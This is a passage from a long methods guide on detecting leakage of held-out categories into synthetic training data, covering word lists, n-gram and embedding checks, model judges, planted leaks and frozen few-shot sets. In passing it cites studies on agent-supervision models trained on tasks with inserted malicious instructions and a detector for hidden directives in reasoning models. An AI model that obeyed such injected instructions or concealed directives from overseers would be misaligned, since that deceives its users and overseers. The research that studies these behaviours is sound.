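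The correct captions also overlapped with COCO nearly twice as often as the incorrect ones, so a model could do well by choosing the more familiar caption. When Peng and colleagues used only samples without this imbalance, the ranking of the models changed. Removing exposed items can thus make the comparison fairer, but it may leave very few items to test.

If researchers know which categories were in a model's pretraining data, they can keep all the categories and report separate scores for those that were and those that weren't. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) does this for systems that find objects in pictures. Of 752 categories outside the fine-tuning task, 61 had been in the pretraining labels and 691 hadn't. After fine-tuning, the systems found fewer objects from the 61 categories (a drop of 2.8 to 9.3 points) and more from the other 691 (a gain of 2.5 to 4.5 points). A single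 average would have hidden the drop. This method doesn't work for medicine and astronomy, where there is no unexposed group to report.

### Using invented categories

Researchers can instead invent a category that no model could have seen in pretraining. Names for it are easy to generate. In *DERELAB* (2026), a program learns which letters tend to follow each other, uses those patterns to produce new words, and discards real English words, repeated letters and unpronounceable strings. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses invented words in all its tests so that memorisation can't explain a model's success. The T5 results suggest also testing the same words in familiar positions, because difficulty with the words could otherwise look like a failure to generalise.

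A model can still recognise a familiar category under a new name. In *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), models saw a picture with an invented name and later had to name similar objects. They used the invented name least often for objects they already knew and most often for new ones. If the researchers in the hypothetical study only replaced "medicine" with "valin", the student would still recognise a question about doses.

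The category itself therefore has to be new, which makes confidence hard to test. The student can't have learned the answer to a question about an invented branch of science, so low confidence would always be right, and it could score well by stating low confidence whenever a question contained an unfamiliar word. A fair test would first have to teach it some facts about the invented subject, ideally some more thoroughly than others, and then ask about both kinds. The claim would then have to mention this teaching, as Marks and colleagues did for the documents that described their test errors.

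Building the whole training set gives researchers the most control over a model's exposure to a category. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) trained a model from scratch on simple children's stories with two invented groups inserted, "valins", who are poor, and "pezzdens", who are fast. Repeating the same plain statement made the model's knowledge less flexible, for example when the context suggested that a particular pezzden wasn't fast. A mixture of statements, examples and exceptions worked better.

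This control limited the model to 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of the 8-billion-parameter models common in research. Mun and colleagues' tests of existing models showed that some effects of training data change with model size, so a result from a small model may not hold for a larger one.

### Erasing a category from the generator

A study that needs a capable teacher can try to remove the category from it. Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Effective Data Augmentation With Diffusion Models* with DA-Fusion, which uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to make variations of a few real pictures. A classifier then learns from both the real and the generated pictures. The generator, acting as the teacher, had probably seen thousands of boats and aeroplanes in training, so its pictures could give the classifier information that the few real examples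 didn't contain.

Trabucco and colleagues compared two defences. The stronger one is to train the generator further until it no longer produces images of a class when given the class's name. The weaker one is only to remove the name from the generator's prompts.

| Defence | Cost | Largest gain over ordinary augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the class from the generator | Two GPU hours per class | About 5 points |
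| Remove the class name from the prompt | Almost none | About 10 points |

The gains are for two datasets of common objects. The gain was larger under the weaker defence, which suggests that some of it came from what the generator had already learned. A screen for withheld words offers the same kind of protection as removing the name from a prompt, so a clean prompt may leave much of a teacher's prior knowledge available.

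At two GPU hours per class, erasing the 20 classes of the smaller dataset would take 40 GPU hours, and erasing the 80 classes of the larger one would take 160. The erasure targets each class's name, but DA-Fusion then learns a new embedding for the class from the real pictures, which might recover some of the erased knowledge. The classifier was also pretrained on ImageNet, and erasing a class from the generator did not remove the classifier's own exposure.

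Trabucco and colleagues also tested a category that the generator couldn't draw even without erasure: drone photographs of leafy spurge, an invasive plant. When they searched the generator's training data for such pictures, the first picture of the right species was the 35th result, and none of the top results showed it from above. DA-Fusion improved accuracy on this category too. Using a rare category avoids the need for erasure, but it requires finding one and collecting the data.

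Erasing medicine from a language model would probably be harder than erasing boats from an image generator. Facts about the body also appear in writing about cookery, law and gardening, so a thorough erasure could damage the subjects the teacher is supposed to write about, while a partial erasure would leave the researchers unsure how much medical knowledge remained.

### Claiming only what training added

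The easiest remedy is to change the claim. The researchers can test the student on medicine before and after training, and claim only the improvement. If its calibration error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, they could say that training on ten other subjects improved its calibration on medicine, a subject it already knew from pretraining. This requires only one extra evaluation, but it doesn't show how the student would do on a subject that was new to it.

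Subtracting the earlier score doesn't remove the influence of pretraining either. Suppose the student had already learned from the web which medical questions people tend to get wrong, and the study only taught it to express this as a percentage. Its improvement on medicine would be real, but it might not improve at all on a subject whose common errors it hadn't learned in pretraining.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) suggests that exposure in pretraining is a realistic concern, because how well a model generalises after fine-tuning can depend heavily on what it had already learned. The researchers fine-tuned models on new relations based on ones the models already knew. The better a simple linear probe could read the answers to the original relation from the model before fine-tuning, the better the new relation generalised to held-out subjects, with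 a correlation above 0.9.

An improvement over the untrained model may also have little to do with the content of the training. In the MuSR experiment, training on 10,000 rows without duplicates raised Olmo 3's score by 7 points and Qwen3's by 13. Crediting the gain to confidence training would also require a comparison with a student trained on similar data without useful confidence labels.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter where an ability came from. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) compares scores on new photographs of familiar objects with scores on objects that were absent from training. Three classifiers pretrained on ImageNet lost 1.2 to 2.1 points on the unseen objects, while a small network trained from scratch lost 15.4. The networks also differed in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. But a recycling plant needs a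 classifier that works on new rubbish, whether or not ImageNet contained similar bottles. A hospital could take the same view of a well-calibrated student, as long as the student was tested on the hospital's own questions.

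## Automated tests for leaking examples

A careful reader can check four examples by hand, but only a program can apply the same tests to 10,000 generated rows every time the study runs. The tests below stop the run when one of them fails, because reporting a leak isn't enough. KinyaMed's record file contained the evidence of its leak from the start, but everyone ignored it.

Automated tests for leaking examples check the rendered prompt, the full text a model receives after a program fills every slot in the template. The inserted material can include medical content even if the template doesn't. In a pipeline such as CRAFT, that material changes with every request, so checking only the template or a single request would miss most of what the teacher receives.

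### The test suite

The suite runs at two points: before the teacher receives a prompt, and before the student trains on the teacher's rows.

```
function find_leaks(text, sources):
    leaks = []
    if normalise(text) contains a word in WORD_LIST:       add "word"
    if longest_shared_run(text, TEST_ITEMS) >= 8 words:    add "copy"
    if nearest_similarity(text, TEST_ITEMS) >= THRESHOLD:  add "similar"
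    for each category in HELD_OUT and each judge in JUDGES:
        if judge(text, category) is not "no":              add "category"
    if sources is empty or overlaps TEST_SOURCES:          add "source"
    return leaks

for each request:
    prompt = render(template, examples, documents)
    for each part in split(prompt):
        if find_leaks(part.text, part.sources): STOP
    rows += teacher(prompt)

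flagged = rows for which find_leaks returns anything
if flagged: save(flagged) and STOP before training
```

The program splits each prompt into its instructions, examples and documents, so that a judge doesn't overlook one sentence in a long text. Identical parts need checking only once. With two judges and two held-out categories, four fixed examples require 16 judge calls no matter how many requests contain them, while 10,000 rows require 40,000.

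Anything other than a clear "no" from a judge counts as a failure, including an error message or a refusal to answer, and so does a missing source. Otherwise a broken test would look the same as a clean result.

When the suite stops before training, a researcher reviews the flagged rows, deletes the leaks and records a reason for keeping each false alarm. Deleting the leaks may not be enough. If 300 rows pair health questions with lower confidence, something in the teacher's prompt is probably causing the pattern, and the next batch will contain more such rows.

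If the student's prompt contains examples at test time, the suite should also check that prompt, with the test question removed. Otherwise, every medicine question would trigger a false alarm.

The table gives the expected results for the valerian example. The last column is for a version that replaces the advice about the dose and the doctor with "ask someone qualified before drinking a second cup".

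| Layer | Valerian example | Reworded version |
|---|---|---|
| Word list: "medicine", "astronomy", "medical", "medication" | Missed | Missed |
| Word list with synonyms, including "dose" and "doctor" | Caught | Missed |
| Run of eight words shared with a test item | Missed | Missed |
| Nearest test item by meaning, threshold 0.90 | Probably missed | Probably missed |
| Model judge | Probably caught | Probably caught |
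| Source identifiers | Missed, unless a test item has the same source | Same |

All five layers check only the text and its recorded sources, so they can't detect a trait that a teacher passes on through unrelated material such as lists of numbers.

### Words, inflections and synonyms

The first layer checks for token leaks. It converts the text to lower case, standardises accents and hyphens, splits it into words and reduces each word to a base form, so "doses" and "dosing" both match "dose". It processes the word list the same way and compares whole words, so "star" doesn't match "start".

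Reducing words to a base form can cause false matches. Some common programs cut "organization" to "organ", so a medical word list could flag a history question about a trade organization.

Researchers tend to begin a word list with names for the subject. They can extend it by counting words and adding those that are much more frequent in the medicine test items than in questions on the ten permitted subjects. This should find words such as "dose", "symptom" and "patient", which are easy to forget when starting from the word "medicine".

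Exact matching works best when the withheld information has only one written form. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) describes a search for where a model's written reasoning first reveals the correct answer. For competition mathematics, where every answer is a whole number, a program searched for that number standing alone. For multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, the researchers used a model judge because the answer could appear as an option, a paraphrase or a structured solution. A subject like medicine can appear in many more forms than a single answer.

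### Shared runs of words

The second layer looks for copied text. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. If $G_n(a)$ is the set of n-grams in text $a$, the Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number in either:

$$J_n(a,b) = \frac{|G_n(a) \cap G_n(b)|}{|G_n(a) \cup G_n(b)|}$$

It is 0 when the texts share no n-grams and 1 when their sets are identical.

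Suppose a medicine test item asks, "How much valerian extract should an adult take before bed?" The teacher's example asks, "How much dried valerian root should go in a cup of tea?" A harmless gardening question asks, "How much water should an adult cactus take before winter?" Their similarities to the test item are:

| Length of run | Valerian example | Cactus question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 4/18 = 0.22 | 7/13 = 0.54 |
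| 2 words | 1/19 = 0.05 | 4/14 = 0.29 |
| 3 words | 0 | 1/15 = 0.07 |
| 4 words or more | 0 | 0 |

At short lengths, the harmless question scores higher than the leaked one, because short runs mostly reflect phrasing such as "how much". At longer lengths, both questions score zero. No threshold separates them correctly at any length.

The standard test for copied benchmark questions looks for long runs of shared words. Two people writing separately will rarely choose the same ten words in a row, so a shared run of that length is strong evidence of copying. But the test is poorly suited to detecting leaks from a held-out category such as medicine. Two separately written medicine questions will almost never share a run that long, so the test will almost always return zero for them, even if medicine has leaked.

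In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to supervise AI agents, using material built from 5,288 tasks. They checked the training text for overlap with six groups of text from two test benchmarks. Every group had 0% overlap for sequences of ten words and of 13 words. They found "non-negligible" overlap for short sequences and attribute it to common English words and general task vocabulary.

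The training and test tasks nevertheless were of the same kinds, since both included harmful requests and ordinary tasks into which an attacker had inserted malicious instructions. The audit is good evidence that the test items weren't copied into the training data, which is what Sun and colleagues set out to check. But it would have returned the same zeros if someone had wrongly claimed that malicious instructions were a held-out category.

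The same pattern appears in Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CHIMERA*, who used language models to write 9,225 questions in eight subjects. To compare the training questions $T$ with the test questions $S$, they found the closest test question for each training question and averaged the results:

$$\text{Score}_n = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\max_{s \in S} J_n(t,s)$$

For GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was zero at 8 and 13 words, although the training questions include physics and chemistry, which GPQA-Diamond also tests.

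For Humanity's Last Exam, a broader test, the score was zero for 13-word runs and 0.00000789 for eight-word runs. Multiplying the second score by the 9,225 training questions gives a total similarity of about 0.07. No single question's similarity can exceed that total, which rules out an exact copy. In a much larger dataset, the average could hide an exact copy, because one copy among a million questions would add only 0.000001 to the score. The suite therefore checks each text's longest shared run separately.

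This layer is still worth keeping because it takes little compute and catches benchmark questions that the teacher model reproduces. Also comparing the generated rows with the few-shot examples would find the 40 or so near-copies of the valerian question.

### Nearest neighbours by meaning

The third layer compares meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the program measures how closely two lists $u$ and $v$ point in the same direction:

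$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A similarity of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. The program finds the test item most similar to each text and raises an alarm if their similarity exceeds a threshold.

Embedding models differ in how high their similarities usually are, so a threshold needs a baseline. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which also trained a model to supervise agents, measured the similarity between each training instruction and its nearest neighbour in the same training set. The average was 0.78 in one set and 0.83 in the other. The average similarity between a test instruction and the nearest training instruction was lower, ranging from 0.64 to 0.74 across five benchmarks. At least 99.7% of test instructions had no training neighbour at 0.90 or above.

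These figures make it unlikely that near-duplicate instructions explain the model's scores. But all of this material concerned safe and unsafe actions by AI agents, so texts can share a subject and still have a similarity far below 0.90. A threshold that high detects paraphrases, not whether texts belong to the same category.

Similarity also doesn't show whether an overlap affected the results. Descriptions of the agents' tools were more alike than the instructions were, so Zheng and colleagues removed 186 training examples with closely matching tools, out of 3,000, and retrained the model. Average accuracy rose from 79.2% to 80.9%, which suggests the matches hadn't inflated it.

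To look for category leaks, researchers could compare a text with permitted material as well as with the test. Let $H$ be a collection of held-out items and $P$ a collection of permitted ones:

$$\text{margin}(x) = \max_{h \in H}\cos(x,h) - \max_{p \in P}\cos(x,p)$$

A positive margin means the text is closer to the held-out category than to anything permitted. The valerian question resembles questions about both herbs and sleeping pills, so its margin could be positive or negative. Someone also has to check the permitted collection by hand, because if another question about herbal doses is already in it under "gardening", the valerian question will have a close permitted neighbour and pass.

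### A model as judge

The fourth layer uses a language model to check whether the text belongs to the held-out category. It is the only layer designed to detect a category leak regardless of its wording.

*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) provides a useful starting point, a judge that checks whether a hint for a mathematics problem reveals the answer. The prompt limits the judge's reply to "yes" or "no" and instructs it not to solve the problem. Both instructions make sense here too, since the judge should classify the valerian question rather than work out how much root to use.

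One part of that prompt has to change. It tells the judge to answer "no" if the hint gives only a method or part of the setup. *Reasoning that Travels* describes a similarly strict rule, under which the complete answer must appear in one continuous statement. These rules are appropriate for answer leaks, but a category judge should also report partial and indirect matches. A suitable prompt might be:

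> Could this text, or any part of it, serve as a question, an answer or a worked example in a test of medicine? Answer "yes" even if it also belongs to another subject or uses no medical terms. Do not answer any question in the text. Reply only "yes" or "no".

The judge shouldn't see the label "gardening", which could persuade it that the question is permitted. Each held-out category should have its own call.

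The judge's prompt contains the word "medicine", which is harmless as long as the judge's output never reaches the teacher. Some pipelines send a rejected row back to the teacher with the reason. A message such as "rejected because this is a medical question" would put the held-out category into the teacher's prompt. The program should instead discard the row and send the original request again.

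### Source identifiers

The fifth layer compares identifiers instead of text. Every example, document and test item carries identifiers for the person, document, template and seed sentence it came from, and the program looks for matches between the training side and the test side. A generated row inherits the identifiers of everything in its prompt. If an example came from the same herbal handbook as a medicine test question, every row generated from that example carries the handbook's identifier.

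*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a leak that such a check can find, in a system trained to detect errors in models' reasoning and classify them by type. The researchers first divided the data by attempt, so a model's first attempt at a question could be in the training set while its second was in the test set. When they kept all attempts at a question together, the score for classifying errors fell from 0.657 to 0.613. The score for detecting errors barely changed, from 0.752 to 0.753, which shows that a leak can affect one result without affecting another from the same data.

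They also found that their system had been using the number of steps in the reference solution, which nobody would have for a new question. Including it had raised the detection score from 0.717 to 0.791. They removed it and added a line of code that rejects any such input. Researchers can likewise add a permanent test for each leak they find.

### Two judges and 700 harassment prompts

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) used model judges to protect a held-out category in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They asked whether safety training on one kind of harmful request makes a model safer on others. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained only to be helpful, which gave unsafe answers more than 90% of the time. They then trained it on 500 harassment prompts with safe answers and 500 ordinary helpful examples, and tested it on requests about chemical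 and biological weapons.

A harassment prompt might also belong to the held-out category of chemical and biological content, for example if it threatens to poison someone. To prevent this overlap, the researchers had Claude and Gemini each check 700 candidate prompts for chemical or biological content. They removed the two flagged prompts and chose 500 from the rest. For a second pair of categories, they screened 700 prompts about illegal acts for misinformation, and neither model flagged any.

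They conclude that the screening guarantees that the harassment-trained models "never saw any chemical/biological content during training". But the screening they describe covers only the prompts. The protocol doesn't mention the safe answers, which a much larger model, Hermes 3, wrote by criticising and revising the original model's responses, or the 500 helpful examples, which were half of the training data. An answer that refuses to help with harassment could add that poisoning someone is wrong, and a helpful example could explain a chemical reaction.

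Del Pinal and colleagues also claim, more narrowly, that leakage in the prompts can't explain the generalisation. The screening supports this claim much better than it supports the guarantee, although the protocol gives no measured error rate for the judges. Their main result probably doesn't depend on the guarantee. Even the least successful of the narrowly trained models gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original model, and a few stray remarks about poison seem unlikely to have caused such a large change. Running both judges on each model's 1,000 finished training examples would have taken only 2,000 calls per model and brought the evidence closer to the guarantee.

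The categories were also chosen to be far apart, which made the judges' task easier. Medicine is much closer to cookery and gardening than chemical weapons are to harassment, so the invented study will probably have more borderline cases and more errors.

### Measuring what the tests miss

A test that has never raised an alarm may be working on clean data or may be broken. To tell the difference, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. Three figures describe the result:

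- Recall is the share of real leaks that the test catches.
- Precision is the share of its alarms that are real leaks.
- The false alarm rate is the share of clean texts that it flags.

Many papers report F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

However, an F1 score doesn't determine recall. An F1 of 0.70 could come from a detector that catches every leak but raises many false alarms, or from one that raises no false alarms but catches only 54% of leaks. The second is much worse for a leak test, because researchers can review false alarms but never see the leaks the detector misses.

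*Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a detector that looks for signs of hidden instructions in the reasoning that models write. On 120 hand-labelled texts, every alarm was correct, but the detector missed between 27% and 33% of the real cases, depending on how the researchers combined two rounds of labelling. Its F1 would be between 0.81 and 0.85, which makes it look more useful for this purpose than it is.

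The labellers in that study did not know the detector's verdict. Knowing that the test had passed a text might have inclined them to agree with it.

Real leaks may be rare, so a small random sample of texts to label could contain none. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes a solution, which is to sample flagged and unflagged events separately. The researchers took 30 events at random from the 1,020 that their detector had flagged and 30 from the 2,148 that it hadn't, then weighted each group by its size. Each flagged event in the sample stood for 34 events, and each unflagged one for about 72.

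Suppose the invented study's suite flags 400 of 10,000 rows, and the researchers label some from each group:

| Group | Rows | Labelled | Real leaks among those labelled | Estimated leaks in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 100 | 75 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 9,600 | 300 | 2 | 64 |

The estimated recall is 300 out of 364, or 82%. Without the weights, it would appear to be 75 out of 77, or 97%. The estimate of 64 missed leaks is based on only two rows, so it is very rough.

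### Planted leaks

A planted leak is a leaking example that researchers insert on purpose to see whether the suite catches it. Planting makes it possible to test kinds of leak that are too rare to find in a sample. For the invented study, it could work like this:

1. Someone who hasn't seen the word list writes 200 short medicine examples disguised as permitted subjects, such as a cookery question about a diabetic guest. Half of them avoid obvious medical words.
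2. The same person writes 200 harmless examples that look suspicious, such as a recipe with star anise or a law question about a hospital's parking.
3. A second person confirms which examples belong to a held-out category.
4. The researchers use half of each set to choose the word list, thresholds and judge prompt. They measure recall and false alarms on the other half.
5. They place some of the leaks in real rendered prompts and generated rows, and check that the whole program stops.
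6. They delete every planted leak and run the suite again before sending anything to the teacher or student.

Step 5 can reveal faults that the earlier steps can't, such as a program checking the template before filling it or ignoring the last item in a list. Repeating a few planted leaks at the start of every run would also show whether a provider had changed the judge model.

Results should be reported separately for each layer and each kind of leak. A suite that catches 95% of planted leaks overall may catch every example with a medical word but miss many without one.

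False alarms also matter because most rows are clean. If 300 of 10,000 rows leak, a test with 90% recall and a 2% false alarm rate flags 270 leaking rows and 194 clean ones. Reviewing 464 rows is practical. At a 20% false alarm rate, researchers would have to review 2,210 rows and might start approving them without reading them.

Planted leaks may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether small models could tell correct reasoning from incorrect, using both errors that Gemini had inserted into correct reasoning and errors that other models had made naturally. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on correct and incorrect reasoning, where guessing gives 50%.

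| Small model and task | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, mathematics | 86.5% | 79.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B, mathematics | 85.2% | 70.4% |
| Phi-3-Mini, law-school logic | 64.6% | 83.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, law-school logic | 65.1% | 81.4% |

A test using only planted errors would have overstated how well the small models did on natural errors in mathematics and understated it in logic. The natural errors came from problems that several models had got wrong, so the two sets differed in their problems as well as their errors.

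Roytburg and colleagues rejected any planted error that changed the length of the reasoning by more than 15%, used a giveaway phrase such as "I made a mistake", or left the final answer correct. Similar rules would improve planted leaks. Each should be about as long as the example it replaces and contain no hint that it is a test. Researchers can also make the set of leaks less artificial over time by adding real ones from earlier runs.

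### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a person reads 300 randomly chosen rows and finds no leaks. The true leak rate could still be above zero. If a share $p$ of all rows leaks, the chance of finding none in $n$ random rows is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that would still give a clean sample at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ when $p$ is small, gives

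$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is known as the rule of three. With 300 clean rows, the upper limit is 3/300, or about 1%, with 95% confidence.

In a dataset of 10,000 rows, 1% is 100 rows. That could be enough to matter, because in the SCAN experiments by Loula and colleagues, commands making up about 0.4% of the training data changed the result. Lowering the upper limit to 0.4% takes 750 clean rows, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000.

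The rule assumes that the checker never misses a leak. If the checker has recall $R$, the limit becomes $3/(nR)$. With 300 rows and a recall of 70%, the limit is 1.4% instead of 1%. The rows must also be a random sample of the dataset that the student will train on, not the first 300 rows or rows from a previous batch.

The same rule applies to the tests themselves. A suite that catches all 30 planted leaks of one kind could still miss up to 10% of similar leaks. *Reasoning that Travels* checked 50 of the model judge's decisions by hand on each of two datasets and found no disagreements. If each set of 50 was a random sample, the judge could still be wrong about 6% of the time on either dataset.

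Del Pinal and colleagues' judges flagged none of 700 prompts. They screened every candidate, so the result has no sampling error. The only uncertainty is what the judges missed, and screening more prompts with the same judges wouldn't reduce it.

### When two judges miss the same leak

Using two judges seems to offer strong protection. If each misses 20% of leaks and their errors are unrelated, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But if they always miss the same leaks, the second judge adds nothing and the figure stays at 20%. In general, for judges with miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their misses,

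$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If two judges each miss 20% of leaks and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% of leaks get past both judges, three times as many as if their misses were independent.

Different judges' errors are likely to be somewhat correlated. Language models learn from much of the same web text, in which valerian tea may appear more often as a household remedy than as a drug. Judges given the same prompt also share any ambiguity in it, such as whether "medicine" includes nutrition. Some leaks are also harder for every judge to catch, as a question about a second cup of tea is than one that mentions insulin.

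A judge may also share assumptions with the teacher. In *CHIMERA*, GPT-5 wrote the questions, and both GPT-5 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, had to approve each one. Using two judges should remove more errors than using one, but a misconception that led GPT-5 to write a faulty question could also lead it to approve it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can share biases with the models that generate the data.

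Adding more judges helps less when they share the same weaknesses. Gulaya (2026) used a panel of five language models in *Beyond Recall* and says that no robustness check resolves the limitation that language models, as a class, are not independent of one another.

Researchers can plant leaks to measure how often two judges miss the same ones. Suppose each judge misses 20 of 100 planted leaks. If their errors were unrelated, they would both miss about four. If they both miss 15, the second judge has caught only five leaks that the first one missed. Judges from different companies, with differently worded prompts, may share fewer errors, and raising an alarm when either answers "yes" takes advantage of any differences between them. Researchers should still have people label a random sample of the texts that both judges passed, because comparing the judges can't reveal a leak that neither recognised.

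## Freezing the example set

To freeze the few-shot examples, researchers choose and check a small set before the runs, record a fingerprint that shows any later change, and use exactly that set throughout. The set must be small enough for a person to read, because a person can catch leaks that every automated judge misses.

### What to freeze

Freezing the text of the examples isn't enough, because other parts of the study also determine what the model reads and whether any of it counts as a leak.

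| Part | A change that would matter in the invented study |
|---|---|
| Examples, including answers and confidences | Someone swaps the rose question for the valerian question |
| Order | The example with 60% confidence moves to the end, where it may have more influence |
| Template | A new instruction tells the teacher to be careful with health topics |
| List of held-out categories | The researchers decide that medicine includes nutrition, after approving a cookery question about vitamins |
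| Code that fills the prompt | An update changes where the examples' answers appear |

A few-shot template has parts that are easy to overlook. EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference* describes the settings of the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks. These include separate settings for the few-shot examples, which control the format of questions, answers and options, the text that separates them, and any words that introduce an answer.

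An update to the evaluation code could also change the prompts, even if the examples and settings stay the same. For example, the May 2026 release notes for *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) list a fix for MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. In chat format, the harness had been putting the examples' answers in the user's part of the conversation. The notes for an earlier version list a fix for a fault that stopped the harness from applying the few-shot settings to the examples. Neither fault necessarily exposes a held-out category.

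### The procedure

For the invented study, the researchers could freeze a set like this:

1. Write down the held-out categories, with a ruling on each borderline subject, such as nutrition.
2. Draw candidate examples at random from permitted material that shares no source with the test. Quotas are fine, such as two examples with low confidence, as long as nobody consults held-out scores.
3. Run the automated tests on every candidate and on the rendered prompt.
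4. Have someone who knows the held-out list, and preferably didn't choose the examples, read every one in full. Replace any that fail and repeat steps 3 and 4.
5. Compute a hash of the result and store it where nobody can quietly change it.
6. Recompute the hash at the start of every run, and refuse to run if it differs.

The valerian question would probably fail at step 4, because a reader who has medicine in mind and only four examples to read is unlikely to overlook advice to check a dose with a doctor.

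A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a string of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing even a comma gives a different one. Researchers can publish the string before the first run, which commits them to the example set without revealing the examples.

```
function fingerprint():
    prompt = render(template, examples, question = "PLACEHOLDER")
    return sha256(prompt + HELD_OUT_LIST + CODE_VERSION)

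once, after the checks:
    FROZEN_PROMPT = render(template, examples, question = "PLACEHOLDER")
    FROZEN_HASH   = fingerprint()

at the start of every run:
    if fingerprint() != FROZEN_HASH: STOP

for each prompt about to be sent:
    replace its question with "PLACEHOLDER"
    if the result != FROZEN_PROMPT: STOP
```

The final check runs on the text the model is about to receive, so it also catches an old prompt loaded from storage. If each request includes a new web document, as in CRAFT, the document needs a placeholder too.

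A matching hash shows that the example set hasn't changed, but not that it is free of leaked examples. If the researchers had frozen the set with the valerian question in it, the hash would still have matched on every run. When they find such a mistake, they should make a new version of the set, repeat all six steps, and rerun everything that used the old version.

### Frozen sets compared with fresh draws

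Many pipelines draw new examples for each prompt instead. Suppose 2% of a large pool leaks and each prompt contains eight examples drawn at random. The chance that a prompt contains at least one leak is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^8 \approx 0.149$$

A single frozen set of eight has the same 15% chance of containing a leak. With a pool of 1,000 examples and 10,000 prompts, the two methods compare like this before anyone reads the examples:

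| | Fresh draw for each prompt | One frozen set |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of prompts that leak | 15% | 15% |
| Chance that no prompt leaks | Practically zero | 85% |
| Prompts affected if there is a leak | About 1,500 | All 10,000 |
| Examples to read | 1,000 | 8 |

If nobody reads the examples, freezing replaces a moderate leak that is almost certain with a small chance of a severe one. The advantage comes from reading them. Suppose a reader catches 80% of leaks and replaces them with clean examples. Each example then has a 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4% chance of being a leak that the reader missed, so the chance that the frozen set still leaks falls to

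$$1 - (1 - 0.004)^8 \approx 0.032$$

The same reader could check the whole pool, but would miss about four of its 20 leaks. This would take 125 times as much reading, and about 3% of freshly drawn prompts would still leak. The reader would probably become less careful long before the thousandth example.

Freezing the example set matters most for a strict claim, such as that no prompt contained anything about medicine. After the check, this claim has about a 97% chance of being true for the frozen set. For fresh draws it is almost certainly false, because 10,000 draws would include the four remaining leaks many times.

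The gap is much smaller when the pool is small. CRAFT's largest pool had 32 examples, which a person can read in one sitting. Researchers could freeze a pool of that size and still draw from it at random.

### Using several frozen sets

A fixed set may be unrepresentative. If all eight examples are short factual questions, the student might do worse on long medicine questions than it would with a different eight, and you couldn't tell from a single score. Drawing new examples each time averages out the effect of any particular set.

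Several frozen sets give most of the same benefit. The researchers could prepare five sets of eight examples, run the test with each, and report the average and the range. Reading 40 examples is still manageable. With five sets instead of one, the chance that at least one leaks rises from 15% to 55% before the researchers read the examples, and from 3% to 15% afterwards. But a remaining leak would usually affect only one of the five scores, and an unusual score would be a reason to reread that set.

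Testing several example sets takes more compute when the examples are in a teacher's prompt. One option is to use each of five sets for 2,000 of the 10,000 requests and train one student on all the rows. This limits the influence of any one set, but it doesn't show how much the result depends on the examples. Training a separate student for each set would show that, but it would take five times as much compute.

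### Choosing examples by their held-out scores

Suppose the five sets give calibration errors on medicine of 0.11, 0.12, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14, an average of 0.124. If the researchers reported only the set that scored 0.11, they would be using the medicine test to choose their examples. That would be a selection leak even if none of the 40 examples mentioned medicine.

Selection can raise a score even when every option is equally good. Suppose 12 prompts each have a true accuracy of 60%, and the researchers test each on 100 held-out questions. Luck alone gives each measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points, and the best of 12 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean on average:

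$$0.60 + 1.63\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100}} \approx 0.68$$

The winning prompt would therefore appear to score 68%. Real prompts tend to fail on the same questions, so the gain from luck would usually be smaller. If some prompts really are better, selection also brings a real gain, but the researchers needed held-out answers to get it.

An early study of GPT-style models measured how much this mattered. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, tested nine models, from 82 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. For each kind they had about 12 candidate wordings, and each prompt contained five solved examples. They compared choosing the wording by its accuracy on held-out questions with two methods that use only the five examples:

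- Cross-validation hides each example's answer in turn and measures how well the model predicts it from the other four.
- Minimum description length measures how well the model predicts each example's answer from the examples before it.

Wordings chosen on held-out questions scored 5 to 7 points higher on average than those chosen by cross-validation or minimum description length. These methods closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, against 9% by chance. Using up to 40 examples brought no clear improvement in the smaller models. Perez and colleagues appear to have scored the best wording on the same questions they used to choose it, so luck may explain part of the gap.

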